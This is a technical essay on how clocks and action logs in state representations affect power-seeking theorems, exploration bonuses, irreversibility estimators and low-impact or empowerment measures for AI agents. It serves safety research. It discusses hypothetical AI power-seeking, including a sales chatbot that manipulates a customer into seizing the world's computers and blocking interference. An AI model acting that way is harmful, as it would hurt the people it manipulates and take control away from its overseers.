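Turner accepts that most unstructured goals over logs favour no particular action. To explain why, he points to a construction by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Take any policy, however pointless. Let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1, the maximum, at every step. So a robot that constantly twitches is maximising a utility function, and so is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others made this observation before Shah.

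The construction needs a small correction if an episode can end early. Suppose the policy walks the robot off a ledge on the second of ten steps and so scores 2. A rival that steps aside instead, then does what the policy would have done for the remaining eight steps, could score 9. One commenter's fix is to give 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy, so that the rival scores 1. Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite horizon with no terminal states, where either version works.

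If the state includes a log, U is a reward function over states, because the log contains both h and a. Without a log, many policies have no such reward function. For example, rewarding the robot for being in particular rooms can't make it prefer to alternate left and right in the cellar, because every sequence of actions there gives the same sequence of rooms.

Shah argued against inferring from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that a highly capable agent must pursue goals in the world and therefore seek resources. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. But if the utility function can depend on the whole history, every policy maximises some utility function, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an agent that only twitches.

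Turner later connected this to his counting results. Each coherent preference ordering corresponds to one utility function, apart from the choice of scale and zero point. If we relabel the outcomes, the utility function changes by the same relabelling:

u′(o) = u(φ(o))

where φ is now a permutation of outcomes. The share of variants that favour staying alive is therefore the same for coherent orderings as for utility functions. If we know that an agent has coherent preferences over observations, this is some evidence that it will try to stay alive. If its preferences are over complete histories of actions and observations, coherence tells us nothing about what it will do.

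The evidence assumes that relabelled preferences are comparably likely, which might not be true under a real training process. One later critic of Shah's post objected that training which grades outcomes would penalise an agent for running in circles, and so would remove strange preferences over histories. That may well be right, but it is a claim about training that doesn't follow from coherence, and Shah himself thought there were separate reasons to expect people to build goal-directed systems.

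### A salesperson with one goal

Ofer found it hard to believe that adding a log could remove instrumental convergence from a complicated, realistic world. He imagined a chatbot working as a salesperson in a world like ours. The state lists the position of every atom, and the chatbot's text appears somewhere in this world. The chatbot's reward is the money the customer pays. Some message might manipulate the customer into starting a process that seizes most of the world's computers, prevents anyone from interfering, and makes the recorded payments enormous. If so, an optimal policy would send that message or do something at least as profitable.

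Turner replied that this is only one reward function, and that instrumental convergence concerns most reward functions. He also argued that the world's complexity makes no difference. If every sequence of messages leads to its own state, the world has the same state graph as a simple program that writes one string after another. Nothing that happens in the world can stop the agent from writing. Most reward functions for the simple program don't favour any particular string, and the two graphs are identical, so the same must be true of the complicated world.

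This works as an argument about all possible reward functions, but matching the two graphs ignores what the states mean. A goal such as "receive as much money as possible" is natural in the world of atoms, but in the string-writing program it becomes a table that assigns values to strings for no visible reason. If people are likely to assign the money goal and unlikely to assign the table, predictions for the two worlds should differ.

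Ofer was thinking of the goals we are likely to encounter. He pointed to Nick Bostrom's informal definition, which requires only a wide range of goals, and said a uniform draw from all possible reward functions seemed irrelevant. Turner also expects instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people want to give an agent are much more structured than random preferences over histories. By this point they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mostly about whether a tie between random goals should count against the measure.

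### Worlds that record their own past

Turner also objected that Ofer's log is physically strange, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. Ofer had compared the log to a security camera whose footage is part of the state. Turner pointed out that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the footage, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction apply.

Ofer responded by putting the robot in a box instead of destroying it. The robot can still move, but it can't affect anything outside, which is nearly as bad as being destroyed if the box is a small part of the world. Suppose the robot has nine moves left, with four visibly different options for each, and the camera can still see it. A free robot and a boxed robot can each produce 262,144 different recordings, while a destroyed robot can produce only one. For random goals over complete recordings, the free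 and boxed robots are therefore tied, and both are almost always better off than the destroyed one, so Turner's objection supports a preference for survival but not for freedom.

Ofer didn't think a separate recording device was necessary. If a state lists the position of every atom, different actions may always leave different traces. The condition is that someone could work out the agent's complete action history from any state the agent can reach. He claimed that every deterministic, time-reversible world meets this condition, except where several actions have exactly the same effect.

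Turner later granted much of this in a note to his work on pixel flipping. He wrote that reversible dynamics with full observability are basically equivalent to recording actions, because each action history leads to its own world state.

Both statements need "reversible" to mean that the present state determines both the previous state and the action that followed it. Being able to undo every action isn't enough. In the pixel-flipping world, a living agent sees the whole image and can undo any flip by repeating it. Yet flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the image doesn't determine which pixel was flipped last. Reversible laws of physics aren't enough either when the agent's messages appear from outside the physical system, because running the laws backwards requires knowing what appeared and when.

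A finite world can't keep such a record forever. With N states and k actions, there are kN combinations of state and action, and each would need a different next state. Only N states are available, so this is impossible when k is at least 2. With a deadline, the record may still fit. Fifty choices among 10,000 actions give 10²⁰⁰ possible histories, and 665 particles with two possible positions each have enough arrangements to store them. Ofer's worry is therefore plausible for a detailed model of a short episode, though real matter might not keep a complete record.

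The example also unrealistically places the agent outside the world it acts on. If the computer running the agent were made of atoms in that deterministic world, each complete state would have only one successor, and the graph wouldn't branch. Ofer and Turner knew that an agent inside its environment raises unresolved problems, and they set these aside by letting the text appear from nowhere.

Partial observation matters because few agents could see such traces. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world isn't fully observable. If the boxed robot's goals concern images from a camera outside the box, all its remaining actions produce the same images. The atoms inside may record every movement, but those differences no longer affect the robot's goals. Turner therefore says reversibility doesn't remove instrumental convergence when the agent can't see the full state.

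That defence covers only goals about observations. An agent with poor sensors often needs a memory, and the memory may include its own past actions. As Turner notes, adding the latest action to each observation turns goals over observation histories into goals over actions and observations, and the tie returns. A designer can also care about parts of the world that the agent never observes.

### Would simple goals ignore the log?

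Ofer proposed weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, probably with a simplicity prior. Such a prior gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. For example, a goal that takes L bits to describe might get a weight proportional to 2^(−L). Ofer expected the log to have little effect under this prior, because the log would be a tiny part of a complex world and few simple goals would involve it.

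Turner wasn't convinced, because some goals about logs are very simple, such as a reward of 1 if the log begins with a certain sequence of actions and 0 otherwise. Ofer answered that being able to write such goals proves little, since no action is better than another under a constant reward function in any environment. Turner challenged him to write a reward function over Pac-Man's states that makes the agent start by circling the level counterclockwise. Turner said such functions exist but seem much harder to specify. Ofer accepted that a log can make such goals easier to write, but he didn't see why that would remove instrumental convergence for most goals under a simplicity prior.

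A simplicity prior over goals about histories favours repetitive sequences of actions. A typical sequence of 50 choices among 10,000 actions takes about 664 bits to specify, while "flip pixel 1 every time" takes very few. The actions in repetitive sequences therefore have an advantage that they lack under a uniform distribution, though this bias has nothing to do with keeping options open. Turner thought a simplicity prior would change the numbers for these goals but not the overall lack of convergence, which doesn't follow given this bias.

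Shah tried to show that power-seeking would remain common under such a prior. If one goal doesn't favour power-seeking, Turner's permutations give N others that do, and he expected these to need only slightly longer descriptions. Ofer found the gap. Choosing one of the N variants takes about log₂ N bits, and describing the environment and the method for finding the permutations takes another c bits. The combined weight of the variants is therefore

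N × 2^(−(L + c + log₂ N)) = 2^(−L) × 2^(−c)

N cancels, however large it is. If c is 100, which Ofer thought too low even for a very simple environment, the argument's lower bound on the variants' weight is less than 10⁻³⁰ of the original goal's weight. The variants might have much shorter descriptions of their own, but the argument doesn't show that, and Shah withdrew the argument.

A simplicity prior also depends on the language used to describe the goals. If a state is a long list of atomic coordinates, "make the first coordinate large" is a short description, while "make the customer pay" requires defining customers and payments in terms of atoms. If the log is a separate entry in the state, "start by going left" is short too. In a language that already has words for money and people, the ranking of these goals by simplicity could be quite different. Ofer's prior can favour ordinary goals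 over goals about logs only if the language makes ordinary goals easy to describe.

Evidence about designers would help more. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) criticises theorems that assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, because we want to know what is likely given the design choices those people will make. A company that wants a sales chatbot will probably reward sales, whether or not the software stores every message sent after the chat window is closed.

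## Learned measures of novelty and reversibility when observations contain a clock

The results so far come from calculations on small environments whose transition rules are known. In larger environments, an agent has to estimate from experience which states are new and which actions it can undo. A clock in the observations can spoil these estimates too. In one case, it left an exploration method unable to learn 14 of 16 tasks.

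### Counting visits

When rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one. Researchers therefore often add an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for visiting states the agent has seldom seen. A common count-based bonus is

b(s) = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited s. The count can cover all of training or only the current episode. Some methods simply pay 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 after that. The total bonus is then the number of distinct states the agent visits, so it resembles an option count restricted to states the agent actually enters.

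In the three-room house, a robot that starts in the hall can earn a bonus of 2 by visiting the kitchen and then the cellar, and it earns 0 if it waits in the hall. If each state includes a timestamp, every plan earns 10 over ten steps, because (hall, 1), (hall, 2) and so on are all new states. The bonus then gives the robot no reason to leave the hall.

Lifetime counts are less fragile if the environment is the same in every episode. The robot can be in (hall, 1) in many episodes, so that count rises and the bonus falls, but the robot has to learn about each room separately at each time step. An episodic count resets to zero at the start of each episode, so its bonus never falls in this way.

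### The time counter in MiniHack

In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied environments that change from one episode to the next. They first tested three exploration methods, RIDE, AGAC and NovelD, each of which includes an episodic count. All three failed to learn on a grid puzzle from earlier work when the count was removed.

They then turned to MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. Each observation contains a symbolic picture of the map, a text message and a list of statistics that includes the agent's position, hit points and the current time step. NovelD multiplies an estimate of how much novelty has increased by an indicator that is 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 otherwise. In its standard form, it counts visits to whole observations.

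Standard NovelD failed on all but two of the 16 tasks, with 50 million training steps and five random seeds per task. Henaff and colleagues attribute this to the time counter, which makes each observation in an episode unique and the episodic bonus constant. They say the counter sometimes stalls, for example when the agent walks into a wall, but that this is relatively rare.

The explanation is convincing because it follows from how the bonus works. NovelD also did better when it counted only the position, only the message or only the picture. However, each of these versions leaves out much more than the counter, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure would remain if only the counter were removed.

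### Hand-chosen features

Counting positions worked very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that require using objects. In one of these, the agent has to find a wand, pick it up and zap it. Most of those steps don't change the agent's position, but each produces a new message. Counting messages therefore worked well on the object tasks and poorly on navigation, where the only message may be that the agent has hit a wall.

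Counting how often each picture appears removes the clock, but the picture can still contain a partial record of the past. With these counts, NovelD solved a six-room task when all the doors started open and failed when they started closed. Opening a door changes its symbol in the picture, so every position the agent has already visited produces a new picture, and the agent receives a novelty reward for retracing its steps after each door.

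The choice of features can even reverse the ranking of two bonuses. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared lifetime and episodic counts on a task with several rooms and a new map in every episode. These were the average rewards:

| What the bonus counts | Lifetime count | Episodic count |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.00 | 0.87 |
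| Message | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The goal is in a different place on each map, so a lifetime count of positions soon stops rewarding visits to places that may matter on the next map. A message that a door has opened indicates progress on any map. Multiplying the two kinds of bonus was more robust, giving 0.83 with positions and 0.97 with messages, but someone still had to choose what to count.

### The elliptical bonus

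Henaff and colleagues' 2022 method, E3B, replaces the count with a comparison of learned features. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the observation. The bonus is

b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over earlier steps in the same episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes C invertible. The bonus is large if the new features point in a direction that earlier ones rarely did. If φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others, the bonus after N earlier visits is 1/(N + λ). The bonus therefore extends count-based bonuses to observations that never repeat exactly.

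This form is partly resistant to a clock. With λ = 0.1, the value used in the MiniHack experiments, and one entry in φ per place, the bonus is 10 for a new place and about 0.9 for a second visit. If φ also has a separate entry for each time step, the bonuses become 20 and about 15.2, so new places still earn a larger bonus, but the relative difference is smaller. If φ instead has one entry for each combination of place and time, the bonus is always 10.

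E3B also trains φ to leave out the clock, using an inverse dynamics model that predicts the agent's action from the features of two consecutive observations. A counter that goes up by one whatever the agent does doesn't help with this prediction, so φ does not need to encode it. Across the 16 tasks, E3B outperformed every other method in the comparison, although it received the whole observation, including the time counter. It did significantly worse when φ was a fixed random network or when the features were taken from the agent's policy.

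E3B ran about 1.5 to 2 times slower than the other methods. A more serious limitation is that it learned to collect messages instead of solving the object tasks when all 78 of their usual actions were available. Many of these actions do nothing except produce a message. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper, for example, produces a message that there is nobody to pay. The message-counting version of NovelD failed in the same way, so Henaff and colleagues removed the irrelevant actions for every method they compared.

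Henaff and colleagues suspect that φ keeps the messages because they help to predict actions. If so, training an inverse dynamics model removes a clock but preserves an action log, because a record of the latest action makes that action trivial to predict. Their agents were in roughly the same position as the robot that is switched off but whose state includes its latest action, where actions with no other effect still lead to new states.

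Inverse dynamics features also suit exploration better than they suit side-effect penalties. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent opens a door and the wind later breaks a vase. The broken vase doesn't help predict the action the agent took just before the vase fell, so training on consecutive observations may discard the delayed damage that a penalty is supposed to catch.

### A potential that rises with time

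Other methods learn about irreversibility from the order of events. A video of a vase breaking looks wrong when played backwards, while a video of a robot crossing an empty room looks fine in either direction. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, use this idea to train a function h, called the h-potential, on the trajectories of a random policy. Training maximises its average rise per step:

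J(h) = E[h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)]

A regulariser keeps h from growing without limit. One option subtracts λ times the squared change in h at each step. If the robot walks from the hall to the kitchen and back, h has to return to its old value, so breaking a vase can produce a lasting rise but ordinary walking can't.

When observations include a clock, h can rise on every step. A change of Δ contributes Δ − λΔ² to the objective, which is largest at Δ = 1/(2λ). The function h = t/(2λ) changes by this amount at every step, so no function can do better. It rises by the same amount whether the robot breaks a vase or crosses an empty square, so it contains no information about irreversibility.

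Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of a clock in a 7 × 7 grid where a vase disappears when the agent enters its square. Without a clock, h rose by a similar amount each time a vase broke and stayed flat when the agent moved without breaking one. They then added an extra image to the state, with every pixel set to t/128, where t was the time step and 128 was the length of an episode. They reported that h "latches on to the clock signal". Its change per step shifted up by a constant, but the spikes for broken vases mostly remained visible. They concluded that such misleading signals might distract the model.

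The result is milder than the calculation predicts, probably because this experiment used a different regulariser, weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network. Suppose h is a weighted sum of the clock and the number of broken vases, with a penalty on the squared weights. The best weight for each is then proportional to its average rise. Adding the clock doesn't change the weight on vases, and it raises h by the same amount at every step. This matches what Rahaman and colleagues saw, although their network was not linear.

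A constant shift in h is easy to correct. Their side-effect penalty is β · max(h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ), 0), which would penalize the agent at every step if h rose with a clock. Subtracting the average change in h would remove this penalty. They subtracted the average change in another environment, where tomato plants dry out a little at every step unless the agent waters them. The corrected signal closely tracked the moisture each plant gained from watering.

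In a separate test without the correction, they ignored changes in h below a fixed threshold. With the penalty, the agent broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often. They report how the clock affects h, but not how it affects an agent trained with this penalty.

### A classifier for which came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a classifier to tell which of two observations from the same trajectory came first. Let ψ(s, s′) be the probability that s′ comes after s, given that both occur. If the agent often moves back and forth between them, ψ is close to 1/2. If it can go from s to s′ but never back, ψ is 1.

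For an action that leads from s to s′, they estimate reversibility as ψ(s′, s), averaged over possible next states if the outcome is random. They prove that this estimate is at least half the probability that the agent will return to s under its policy. A very low estimate therefore means the agent is unlikely to return.

When observations include a clock, the classifier can order every pair by comparing timestamps, so the estimated reversibility is 0 for every action. The theorem still holds, because the probability of returning to the same timestamped state is also 0, but the estimate no longer distinguishes breaking a vase from walking across the room. The h-potential can still spike when a vase breaks, in addition to rising with the clock. The classifier's output cannot spike in this way because the timestamps already make it certain of the order, and learning about vases would not improve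 its predictions.

This is a deduction from the training objective. Grinsztajn and colleagues neither tested nor discussed a visible clock. Their agents observed positions and speeds in a pole-balancing task and small grids in the other tasks. They warn that the classifier can mistake an agent's habits for irreversibility. If an agent always visits one place before another, the classifier gets the same evidence as it would if a door locked behind the agent. They reduce this risk by using agents that keep learning and choose partly at random.

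They also limit how far apart the two observations can be, partly because telling the distant future from the present can be trivial. This limit would help with a clock that ticks once every hundred steps, because most nearby pairs would show the same time, but not with a step counter, which differs even between consecutive observations.

The method worked well without a clock in the observations. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed against a wall may be stuck for good, an agent with a penalty for irreversible steps learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the set. A second version of the method rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold. In a grid where walking on grass spoils it, an agent using this version reached the goal without spoiling any grass during training. With a threshold above 0.4, the agent couldn't reach the goal, probably because the filter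 rejected every route. A clock would have the same effect at any threshold above 0.

### Work since 2025

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticise the precedence classifier for depending on the agent's own behaviour and for using one threshold everywhere. They replace it with a table of running averages, updated after each action by checking whether the agent returns to exactly the same state within K steps. This is simpler but more vulnerable to a clock. If the state includes a step counter, the agent never returns to the same state, so every average falls to 0 and every action gets the same penalty.

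The method also resets the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. It reduced falls by over 99.8% in a cliff-walking task and illegal actions by at least 99.9% in a taxi task. The paper's own tests identify the resets as the critical component, so these figures are weak evidence of the quality of the reversibility estimate. Resets also need an environment that can restore an earlier state.

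For novelty, recent work has concentrated on noise. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, added random noise to the observations of a grid puzzle that NovelD could solve, and NovelD failed completely. Their own method, ETD, still performed well. It rewards the agent for reaching states that are many steps away from everything it has already visited in the episode. For the agent's current policy, the distance they use works out as

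d(x, y) = −log E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y. This is minus the logarithm of reachability, except that reachability uses the best policy instead of the current one.

Adding a clock to observations changes the temporal distance between states, although Jiang and colleagues call this distance invariant to state representations. Suppose a robot in the hall moves left, moves right or waits with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. Without timestamps, waiting earns no bonus because the distance from the hall to itself is 0. With timestamps, each of the three possible next states is at a distance of −log(0.9/3), or about 1.2, so waiting earns the same bonus as entering a new room.

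Success with noise doesn't show that a trained network would avoid this problem. ETD learns distances by distinguishing true future states from randomly chosen ones, and a clock helps a lot with that task, while fresh noise doesn't help at all. Rahaman and colleagues found a similar difference. Random noise in the state only blurred the background around the vase spikes, while the clock shifted the whole signal.

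*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards learning progress. It argues that episodic bonuses based on similarity over-reward random or uninformative states early in training, when the agent has few memories to compare them with. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress bonus faded as exploration came to an end. A step counter should be a minor problem for this method, because a model soon learns to predict it and then makes no further progress to reward.

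Count-based bonuses still have trouble with changing displays, even when observations can repeat. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an alarm whose observations have only four possible labels. Inspecting the alarm produces at most two nonzero observations in the whole history, while keeping its display active lets the agent visit more labels. Over a long enough period, the agent therefore gets a higher count-based bonus for keeping the display active, whereas a clock that always runs makes the bonus uninformative.

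*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies E3B and NovelD, which are both still in use. It notes that E3B's bonus approximates a count of positions in simple navigation tasks, and that both methods score the latest observation even when what matters depends on the history. For example, a robot that has picked up a key may need to revisit a corridor that looks exactly as it did before. Counting complete histories would make every visit new, including that one.

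## Leaving variables out of the target

Most of the failures so far occur because the state has to contain enough to predict what happens next and also serves as the list of outcomes that the measure counts. The simplest repair is to keep the full state for prediction but use only some of its variables to define the target.

### Reaching a set instead of a state

For any set G of states, let

R(x; G) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

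where N is now the number of steps until the agent first enters G. Suppose the state has a timestamp but the only outcome that matters is being in room y. The target is then {y} × all times, which contains every timestamped state in which the robot is in that room. If the clock never stops and the transition rule doesn't depend on the time, this restores ordinary reachability:

R((x, t); {y} × all times) = R(x; y)

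Both sides are 1 if the robot is already in room y. Otherwise, each side is γ times its average value after the best action, and every action leads to the same rooms with the same probabilities in both models. The two sides therefore satisfy the same recursion, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The case γ = 1 follows by taking the limit. The argument also works for histories and action logs, if the target contains every augmented state whose current room is y.

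In the three-room house, a robot in (kitchen, 1) now scores γ for getting back to the hall, and a robot in the cellar scores 0. Relative reachability again gives a penalty of 1/2 for breaking one of two vases and 3/4 for breaking both, even when the state includes an action log.

The option counts return to 10 for the corridor, 4 for the hub and 1 for the off state, which still overrates the corridor. The repair stops irrelevant variables from changing a measure, but it doesn't correct flaws the measure already had.

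### Why not just delete the variable?

Deleting the clock from the state gives the same result if the clock affects nothing. Otherwise, the state may lose the Markov property.

Suppose the door between the hall and the kitchen locks for good at step 5. The robot started in the kitchen, is now in the hall, and wants to go back. A modeller who has deleted the clock sees that going left from the hall sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. If the data contain equally many attempts before and after step 5, the door looks like one that opens half the time. For γ = 0.9, the reachability of the kitchen is then:

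| Model | From the hall at step 3 | From the hall at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock in the state, target (kitchen, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Clock in the state, target "kitchen at any time" | 0.9 | 0 |
| No clock in the state | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Only the middle row is right. The robot can go back at step 3 but not at step 7, and the measure can't distinguish these cases without the clock, even though nobody wants the clock to show a particular time.

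A fuel gauge is a similar example. A robot is at a base at the end of a road, with ten houses spaced one unit of fuel apart. It has ten units of fuel and nowhere to refuel. It drives to the first house and back, which leaves it with eight units. If the target includes the gauge reading, the robot can never get back to "base, ten units", so unreachability counts the short drive as permanent damage. If the target includes only the robot's location, the robot has already returned to it.

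Wasting fuel is still penalized. The robot can now reach only 9 of the 11 locations, but it could have reached all 11 if it had waited at the base, so its undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 2/11. A variable left out of the target affects the penalty only by changing what the robot can reach, so a clock that affects nothing adds no penalty.

### Similarity instead of exact arrival

Krakovna and colleagues proposed another way to relax the target, for environments too large for an agent to reach a given state exactly. Let δ(x, y) be a distance between states. An agent that is in state x when the target is y gets credit e^(−δ(x, y)), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the states become less alike. Similarity-based reachability is the best discounted average of this credit:

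R_δ(x; y) = max over policies of (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ E[e^(−δ(xₖ, y))]

where xₖ is the state k steps later. The undiscounted version uses the expected credit in the distant future.

If δ ignores the clock, assigning distance 0 to any two states in the same room and infinite distance to states in different rooms, the result is the same as with a set-valued target. A robot in (kitchen, 1) that can wait goes to the hall and stays there, and its score for the target (hall, 0) is (1 − γ)(γ + γ² + …) = γ.

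The all-or-nothing distance is 0 if two full states are identical and infinite otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues prove that it reproduces exact reachability, but their proof fully counts every step after arrival, so it requires an agent that can stay in the target state, which is impossible when the state includes a clock. The score for a past state is 0, as before. A future state k steps away scores at most (1 − γ)γᵏ instead of γᵏ, because the agent is there for only one step. In the undiscounted version, every timestamped state scores 0, including those the agent could reach on time. A relative reachability penalty based on these scores would be 0 no matter what the agent broke.

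A distance can also give the clock a small weight, as a comparison of two images might if one corner of each showed the time. Suppose each step of time difference adds c to the distance between states in the same room. For γ = 0.9, a robot in the kitchen gets these scores for the target (hall, 0):

| Weight on the clock | Robot in the kitchen at step 1 | Robot in the kitchen at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
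| c = 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| c = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| c = 1 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |

Even a small weight makes the starting state seem to drift out of reach over time, although the robot is one step from the hall in both columns.

### Goals as sets of states

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to pursue any of a range of goals, and the target is usually already separate from the state. The designer chooses a function φ from states to goals, and the agent has achieved goal g when φ(s) = g. For example, an agent controlling a robot arm may need the arm's joint angles and speeds as input, while the goal is only where a block should end up.

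In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) also use sets to measure human power, defining each goal a person might have as a set of states. They reject goals that consist of single states, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". Adding a clock or a log to the state is such a refinement, since it splits one state into many.

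In a gridworld test, a robot shares a small grid with a person who can't open a locked door. The possible goals are the open cells the person might want to reach. The key and the door affect which cells the person can reach, but they aren't goals themselves. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach.

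The general definition in the 2025 paper is stricter about time. No state in a goal can be reachable from another state in the same goal. This holds, for example, if the states are all terminal or all belong to one time step. The rule is needed because a person gets a reward of 1 in each state in the goal, and the total is a probability only if that can happen at most once. "In the kitchen at step 10" is an allowed goal, but "in the kitchen at any time" isn't, because the person can be there at both step 2 and step 3.

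Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, no longer have this restriction. They stop counting when the person first attains the goal:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ times the expected C of the next state

with C = 0 in terminal states outside g. This is the recursion for R(s; g), except that it uses a model of how the person would actually behave instead of the best policy. "In the kitchen at any time" is now a valid goal. Their model has no cycles, as if it had a clock, but this does no harm as long as the goals group the states sensibly.

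They do require every state to belong to at least one goal, but that doesn't determine how fine the goals should be. The three goals "in room y at any time" meet the condition, and so does a single goal containing every state, which anyone attains automatically.

### Avoiding the choice of goals

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that whoever chooses the goals can misspecify or manipulate them, for instance by splitting one goal into many more variations than another. They therefore consider deriving the goals from the state space. If the state graph is a tree, every state becomes a goal; otherwise, every finite continuation of the present path becomes one.

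This leaves the choice to whoever defines the states. The power measure is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over goals, where each goal a person can attain with certainty and without delay counts as 1. Suppose a person has nine moves left and is in the off state, where none of the four available actions has any effect. If we ignore discounting and assume the person makes no mistakes, the derived goals give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because there is one continuation of each length from 0 to 9. In the hub, the person has about 18.4 bits. If the state includes an action log, every sequence of actions becomes a goal, and the person has 18.4 bits in the off state too. If the goals are instead the four places of the hub and the off state, and the log gets no special status, the person has 2 bits in the hub and 0 in the off state.

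### Deadlines, promises and evidence

Some targets should include the clock. If a robot has to deliver a parcel by step 5, the target is {customer's house} × {0, 1, …, 5}. A robot one step away from the house can still reach this target at step 3 but not at step 5. With a target of "customer's house at any time", the measure would miss this loss because the deadline is left out.

Other goals depend on the past. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the examples "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" and "never enter the room". Neither is a set of states in an ordinary model, because someone eating an apple may be in the same state whether or not they have finished the coffee. If the state includes the history, each goal becomes the set of histories after which it is certain to hold. The apple goal can be achieved partway through an episode, but "never enter the room" is achieved only at the end.

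Adding history to the state can be useful because it lets a designer express more goals, but it causes problems when every history counts as a separate goal. A promise may need only one extra bit, which records whether the robot made it, and evidence may also need only one. If a robot breaks a vase and wipes the security footage, a target that covers only rooms and vases does not penalize the wiping. Adding the variable "footage intact" fixes this without treating every possible recording as a different outcome.

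Damage to any variable left out of the target can go undetected in this way, unless the damage also changes what the agent can reach. If the target consists only of rooms, even breaking the vase incurs no penalty.

### Twenty billion questions

One response is to include so many variables that an AI could hardly do serious damage without changing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want an AI to leave the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. An exact comparison is useless because a complete description of the world with the AI running would never match a complete description of the world without it.

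They therefore describe the world by millions or billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every feature has the same value in both. The list has to exclude anything too closely connected with the AI being on, such as its own electricity consumption, but a whole county's consumption may be acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

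This compares features of the world, while reachability compares what an agent could still do. Naiff and Goel see an advantage in comparing features. An agent can get around some limits on its own abilities by building a second agent, but changes to the features count the same whichever agent causes them.

Adding features can also weaken the measure, depending on how it combines them. One penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest is

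max over v of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

where v is a complete combination of feature values. Suppose the only feature is whether humans are alive, and the AI would certainly kill everyone, who would otherwise certainly survive. The penalty is 1. Now add 50 independent features that are equally likely to be high or low whatever the AI does. No combination has a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰, so the penalty for killing everyone falls below 10⁻¹⁵. Adding up the differences over all combinations and halving the total would keep it at 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and say that softer versions could work too.

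Naiff and Goel's version uses the expected value of the largest difference in any one feature between the actual world and the baseline. With the same 50 random features, it has the opposite fault. Unless both worlds share the same random outcomes, at least one feature almost always differs, so even an idle AI gets nearly the maximum penalty.

### The planetary orbits

Human deaths could count for very little if we instead used physics to choose the features, ignoring atoms and tracking large objects such as animals, mountains and planets. Naiff and Goel review a counterexample by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

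A measure that ignored effects more than a century away would exclude the orbits, but it would also exclude slow harms such as waste that leaks after 200 years, and the designer couldn't derive the cut-off from physics. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to take its features from what people care about.

Krakovna reached a similar view. In the relative reachability paper, she and her colleagues called two methods promising but said they weren't general because they relied on state features. But relative reachability relies on features too, since someone has to decide what distinguishes one state from another. By her 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna thought an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and neutral about human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. She mentioned another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming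 pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is special, and the robot can't know whether they would mind without some information about what people want.

She said preferences could enter through the representation, or through weights on the options the agent can reach. The two aren't interchangeable when the state includes an action log. Once the agent departs from the baseline, it loses the same logs whatever it does, so no weights can make breaking two vases worse than breaking one. The designer has to group the logs first, and can then weight the groups.

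### Is this easier than learning all human values?

If an impact measure needs human preferences anyway, a designer might as well try to learn those preferences in full. Krakovna wasn't certain that an impact measure would be easier than this, but she thought a separate, explicit term for low impact might at least make the reward function easier to interpret.

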